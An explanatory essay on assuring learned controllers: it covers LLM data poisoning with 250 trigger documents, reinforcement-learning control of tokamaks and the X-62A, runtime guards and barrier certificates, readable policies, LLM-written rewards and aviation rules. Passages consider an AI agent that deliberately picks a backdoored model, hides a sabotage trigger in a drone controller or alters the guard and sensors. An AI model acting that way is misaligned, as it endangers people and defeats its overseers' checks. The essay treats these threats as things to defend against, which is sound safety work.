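In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how few poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a model. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, each on an amount of text suited to its size. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 did not work reliably. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as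 the smallest, so most researchers would have expected it to require far more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of its training text.

An auditor who samples the data would almost certainly miss the 250 documents. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest model's 260 billion tokens came from about 260 million documents. An auditor who read 10,000 of these at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250. The tests of Choi and colleagues would not help either, because the 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, roughly one-sixtieth as many as the addition that Choi and colleagues caught by retraining.

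Gibberish is a behaviour that is easy to plant and fairly harmless. The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model a subtler behaviour, or that the backdoor would persist through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

The company can do little about a public model that outsiders poisoned years ago, except run the backdoor scanners and test the result. But it can keep the agent from deliberately picking a model with a flaw the agent already knows about, by choosing the starting model itself before the agent begins work and checking the file against the publisher's signature.

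## Learned controllers in service

Several fusion laboratories and the US Air Force already run machines with neural networks that nobody can read. As with the company's small language model, a reviewer can't tell from a full training record what the network will do. But a controller's worst mistakes are often physical events that an instrument can measure, such as flying too low, so operators can enforce limits on the machine without understanding the network.

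### Plasma control in tokamaks

A *tokamak* is a ring-shaped fusion device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland, has 19 control coils whose voltages determine the plasma's position and shape. Engineers normally design several controllers for this job and redo much of the work for each new shape. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced those controllers with a single network of 266,280 weights. It takes about 90 magnetic and electrical measurements and sets all 19 voltages, 10,000 times a second.

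The network learned by trial and error in a simulator, with 5,000 simulations running in parallel for one to three days. Its reward measured how closely the plasma matched the current, position and shape that the researchers specified. Because the simulator was approximate, they varied uncertain quantities, such as the plasma's pressure and electrical resistance, between runs. They also added noise and delays like those of the real hardware. If the plasma reached a state that the simulator modelled badly, or crossed an operating limit, the run ended with a large penalty.

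The researchers then compiled the network and its targets into one binary, so a reviewer would have had to examine a compiled program containing unreadable weights. They tested each binary to confirm that it always produced its output within the 50 microseconds available.

On TCV, a conventional controller formed each plasma and then handed control to the network. In the main experiment, the handover came after 0.087 seconds. The network had no further training on the real machine. In the second or so after the handover, its typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.62 kiloamperes in plasma current and 0.75 centimetres in shape, well within the researchers' goals of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. In other experiments, networks controlled a plasma whose vertical drift can grow within a millisecond, and held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

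Some behaviour became apparent only when a network ran. When the researchers rewarded one network only for the plasma's position and current, it made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability. This was a sensible choice, but nobody had asked for it or could have found it by reading the weights. The real power supplies sometimes stuck at zero when a coil's current changed direction, so the researchers penalised currents near zero during training, and the network learned to apply a higher voltage at the changeover.

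*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) reports up to 65% better shape accuracy in simulation and training that is at least three times as fast. New experiments on TCV support the simulated results. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applies the approach to DIII-D, a larger American tokamak. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), by Seo, Kim and colleagues, addresses a disturbance that can end a plasma discharge. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites a 2026 demonstration of learned magnetic control on DIII-D and related work for machines in China and South Korea, some of it only in simulation.

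All of these are research machines, where losing control of a plasma usually means losing an experiment. Published demonstrations can't establish the failure rate that the operator of a power station would need to know. In the TCV work, the network learned to stay within the limits on coil current because exceeding them lowered its reward, but a penalty in training doesn't prevent the network from exceeding them in service.

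### Flight control on the X-62A

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight software. DARPA, the US defence research agency, says in *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that four developers flew their AI agents on it in December 2022. It reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results. Shield AI, one of the developers, says in *Autonomy for the World* that its agents learned through millions of simulated dogfights.

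Within a year, the agents were flying dogfights against a crewed F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights.

The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Even if all 21 had been dogfights with identical software and no pilot had intervened, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that pilots would have to intervene in fewer than about 13% of flights. Because the software kept changing, the record supports an even weaker claim.

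The Air Force could accept this uncertainty because other systems protected the aircraft. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) explains that the X-62A confines experimental software to part of the aircraft's normal operating range, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover. If the software crosses a limit, a system of "safety trips" switches it off and restores ordinary F-16 handling. The Air Current reports that this system monitors more than 200 limits, dates from the 1990s, and did not change when the AI was added.

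The early trials were also simpler than combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. The Air Force has since begun to address the lack of sensors, and in April 2026 an agent used live infrared data to intercept an airborne target (Kohler, 2026, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). Another project, described in Aerospace America, trained agents in simplified, randomised simulations to avoid missiles and then flew them on the X-62A.

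In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying a modified standard F-16. A pilot still sits in the cockpit and can take back control with a switch.

### How a runtime guard decides

A small drone has no room for a safety pilot. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to train a controller for its delivery drones. Testing alone won't settle whether the controller is safe, since conventional verification of an autonomous control system may require hundreds of billions of hours of tests, according to an estimate that Hobbs and colleagues cite. But the company can install a runtime guard. Lui Sha described the best-known design, the *Simplex architecture*, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). In outline, it works like this:

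1. Engineers write a backup controller that is simple enough to verify. It only has to keep the machine safe, so it can be slow or clumsy.
2. They work out the *safe region*, the set of states from which the backup can keep the machine within its limits indefinitely.
3. While the learned controller is in charge, the guard regularly works out where the machine could be by the next check, assuming the worst command the controller could give.
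4. If the machine could leave the safe region before then, the backup takes over immediately.
5. Once the machine is well inside the region again, the guard can give control back.

Suppose the drone must stay above 20 metres. It descends at no more than 10 m/s, it can brake at 5 m/s², and the guard checks it every 0.1 seconds. From full speed, the drone needs this distance to stop:

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{10^2}{2\times5} = 10 \text{ m}.$$

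It can also fall another metre before the next check, because $10 \times 0.1 = 1$. The guard must therefore take over at

$$20 + 10 + 1 = 31 \text{ m}.$$

If the drone is at 31.5 metres during one check, the learned controller can continue. By the next check, the drone may be at 30.5 metres, where the backup starts braking, and it stops at 20.5 metres.

A guard that also measures speed can intervene later. If the drone is descending at 4 m/s and can accelerate by at most 5 m/s², it can reach 4.5 m/s and fall 0.425 metres before the next check. It then needs 2.025 metres to stop, so the guard doesn't need to take over until 22.45 metres. The company would probably want this version, because a guard that always took over at 31 metres would interfere with many slow, harmless descents.

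ASTM F3269, an industry standard first published in 2017, describes this kind of arrangement for aircraft with functions too complex to verify by ordinary means. Most of the verification effort then goes into the monitor, the switch and the backup. Combat aircraft already apply the same principle to human pilots. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes automatic systems that predict a collision with the ground, roll the aircraft level and pull it up.

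A guard can limit even deliberate sabotage. If the agent had hidden a trigger that made the drone dive, the backup would still stop the dive above 20 metres. But a trigger that sent parcels to the wrong address would get past the guard, which checks only height. The company must also keep the agent from changing the guard, the backup or the sensor readings they use.

### Where the safe region comes from

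For a machine as simple as the drone, engineers can write the safe region as a formula. Let $z$ be the height and $v$ the downward speed, and define

$$h = z - 20 - \frac{v^2}{10}.$$

This is the height left over after a full stop. Every state below 20 metres has a negative $h$. Under full braking, the height falls at $v$ metres per second and the speed falls by 5 m/s every second, so

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -v - \frac{2v}{10}\times(-5) = -v + v = 0.$$

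A drone that starts braking with $h \ge 0$ therefore keeps $h \ge 0$ until it stops. A *barrier certificate* is a function that is negative in every dangerous state and can't fall below zero while the backup is in control. It proves the region is safe without anyone simulating every possible descent.

The same function can correct commands gradually instead of switching controllers. Hobbs and colleagues describe a guard that chooses the permitted command closest to the one the network wanted. A command is permitted if it doesn't bring the machine towards the boundary too quickly. One such rule for the drone is $dh/dt \ge -h$, with time in seconds. If the drone brakes at $a$ m/s², then $dh/dt = -v + va/5$, so the rule becomes

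$$a \ge 5\left(1-\frac{h}{v}\right).$$

| Height at 10 m/s | Height left after a full stop | Minimum braking |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 10 m | None |
| 35 m | 5 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 30 m | 0 m | 5 m/s² |

If the learned controller already brakes at least this hard, its command goes through unchanged. This calculation assumes the guard acts continuously, so a guard that checks every 0.1 seconds would need some extra height.

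An aircraft has too many interacting quantities for such a short formula. Singletary and colleagues instead repeatedly simulated a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state. The guard found the smallest safety margin $m$ along the simulated path, including at its end, and mixed the pilot's command with the backup's:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max(0,\,m)}.$$

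The number $\beta$ sets how close to a limit the guard starts to intervene. Far from any limit, $\lambda$ is almost zero and the pilot has full control. When the margin reaches zero, $\lambda$ is 1 and only the backup's command counts.

In September 2024, a human pilot stood in for an AI to test this guard on the X-62A. Over five flights and 14 test points, the pilot tried to break the limits. The guard kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet in one test and out of forbidden airspace in others. However, the force on the aircraft briefly exceeded the 4 g limit by a fraction of a g, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed.

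*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tests a similar guard with a neural controller, but only in simulation. A flight test with a learned controller would be a useful next step, although a pilot trying to break the limits is already a demanding test of the guard.

### When a guard fails

The guarantee depends on how accurately the guard models the drone. If a heavy parcel reduced the drone's braking to 4 m/s², it would need 12.5 metres to stop. A drone that started braking at 30 metres would sink to 17.5, even though the guard had followed its rule exactly. The company could plan for the heaviest parcel it allows, but the guard would then intervene earlier on every flight.

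A guard also can't respond to hazards it doesn't measure. A drone with only an altimeter could hit a power line at 25 metres. In the X-62A tests, the guard enforced limits on height, position and force but did not control airspeed, and the aircraft sometimes lost speed rapidly. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on the aircraft's pitch and its angle to the airflow.

Some machines have no safe fallback. A hovering drone is safe only while its battery lasts, and over a crowd it may have nowhere to land. In a tokamak, a backup controller would have to control whatever plasma the learned controller had created. Degrave and colleagues think existing methods could probably stabilise their two separate plasmas, but only after a lot of design work, so no backup was ready for that case. Operators can end a discharge instead, but a sudden loss of the plasma can damage a large machine.

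Harm can also build up through commands that are each within the limits. Repeated hard turns may crack a drone's arms after several hundred flights, although none of them would set off a height check. The company can prevent some gradual problems by including the relevant quantity in the safe region, so the guard could, for example, require enough battery charge to fly home. Fatigue is harder to include because somebody first has to estimate how much damage each turn does.

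### Controllers that people can read

Another approach is to replace the network with a controller that a person can read. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, which trains a network and then builds a decision tree that imitates it. VIPER repeatedly lets the current tree control the machine, records what the network would have done in the same situations, and fits a new tree to all the records so far.

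The tree can't copy everything, so VIPER gives more weight to situations where a mistake would be costly:

$$w(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward the network predicts after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. For a drone at 200 metres, every command leads to nearly the same result, so $w$ is small. At 25 metres the wrong command could cause a crash, so $w$ is large and the tree has to match the network closely.

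On the video game Pong, a decision tree with 769 nodes matched the neural network's perfect score. The tree used the positions of the ball and paddles instead of the screen image. On a simplified version of the game, an automatic solver found a starting position from which a smaller tree missed the ball. After the researchers made the paddle slightly longer, the solver proved the smaller tree correct. Such proofs are usually much harder for neural networks.

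Even so, 769 nodes are a lot to read. A reviewer could follow any single decision through about nine questions if the tree were balanced, but would have to study nearly 400 leaves to know everything the tree might do. Trees would probably be even harder to use on TCV, where the controller has to set 19 voltages smoothly from about 90 measurements.

A short program can express smooth adjustments compactly. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma, Murali and colleagues searched for readable programs that could drive a simulated racing car. The programs drove slower laps than a neural network, but they steered more smoothly and handled unfamiliar tracks more reliably.

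Later methods have reduced the loss in performance on some tasks. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports compact tree programs that match the networks they imitate on a range of tasks, and shows that people can edit them to correct unwanted behaviour. The tasks are mostly games and small simulations, so the results don't show that a readable controller could fly the X-62A in a dogfight. A delivery drone's descent is much simpler, and the company could reasonably ask its agent to try a tree or a short program before accepting a network.

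### When a language model designs the training

An AI agent can also produce a controller indirectly, by writing the code that trains it. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a simulator's source code and a description of a task for a simulated robot, and had it write several candidate reward functions in Python. The system trained a controller with each one, gave GPT-4 statistics on the results, and asked it for better versions. GPT-4's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

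Later projects automated more of the preparation. In *DrEureka* (2024), a language model also chose how much to vary physical properties such as friction in the simulator, which helped a real robot dog balance on a yoga ball. In *Eurekaverse* (2024), a language model wrote the obstacle courses for training.

In all of these robot projects, people can read the reward, the simulator settings and the training code, but not the finished controller. Reading the reward can still reveal problems. Suppose the agent's reward for the drone subtracts one point for each second of flight and ten points for each flight that goes below 20 metres. A controller that descends more aggressively, saving two seconds per flight but breaking the limit on one flight in ten, would gain two points per flight and lose an average of one. Training would favour that controller, and a reviewer could find the problem by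 reading a few lines of code.

Even with a good reward, the controller may fail in conditions that the simulator left out, so the company still needs flight tests and a guard. It should also avoid using the agent's reward as the specification for those tests, since any mistake in the reward would carry over to them.

### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by the role people play. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 it can act under human oversight, and at Level 3 it can operate with little or no human intervention in real time. A delivery drone that flies itself would probably be Level 3.

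EASA has no final rules for such a controller. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, linked to the EU's AI Act, and it expects them to maintain the current level of safety. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the specifications cover Levels 1 and 2 and leave reinforcement learning, the method behind the TCV and X-62A controllers, for later. In June 2026 EASA published draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, with comments invited until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

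The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use. The company's drone controller would be easier to assess if its weights stayed fixed, because a controller that changes in service soon differs from the one testers examined.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system performs safely within stated operating conditions, for records of the training data, and for monitoring in service. It does not require anyone to be able to read a network's weights. It also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", because the person needs a realistic role, suitable training and a way to override the system.

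The same paper discusses AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work, which could include an agent that trains controllers. If somebody fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need approval. If people rely on unverified output for safety, the tool needs approval to a standard that matches the risk. A drone company could probably show that a short program with a proof had been fully and independently verified. This would be harder for a network, and the company might do better to ask the regulator to approve the guard and treat everything the network does as untrusted.
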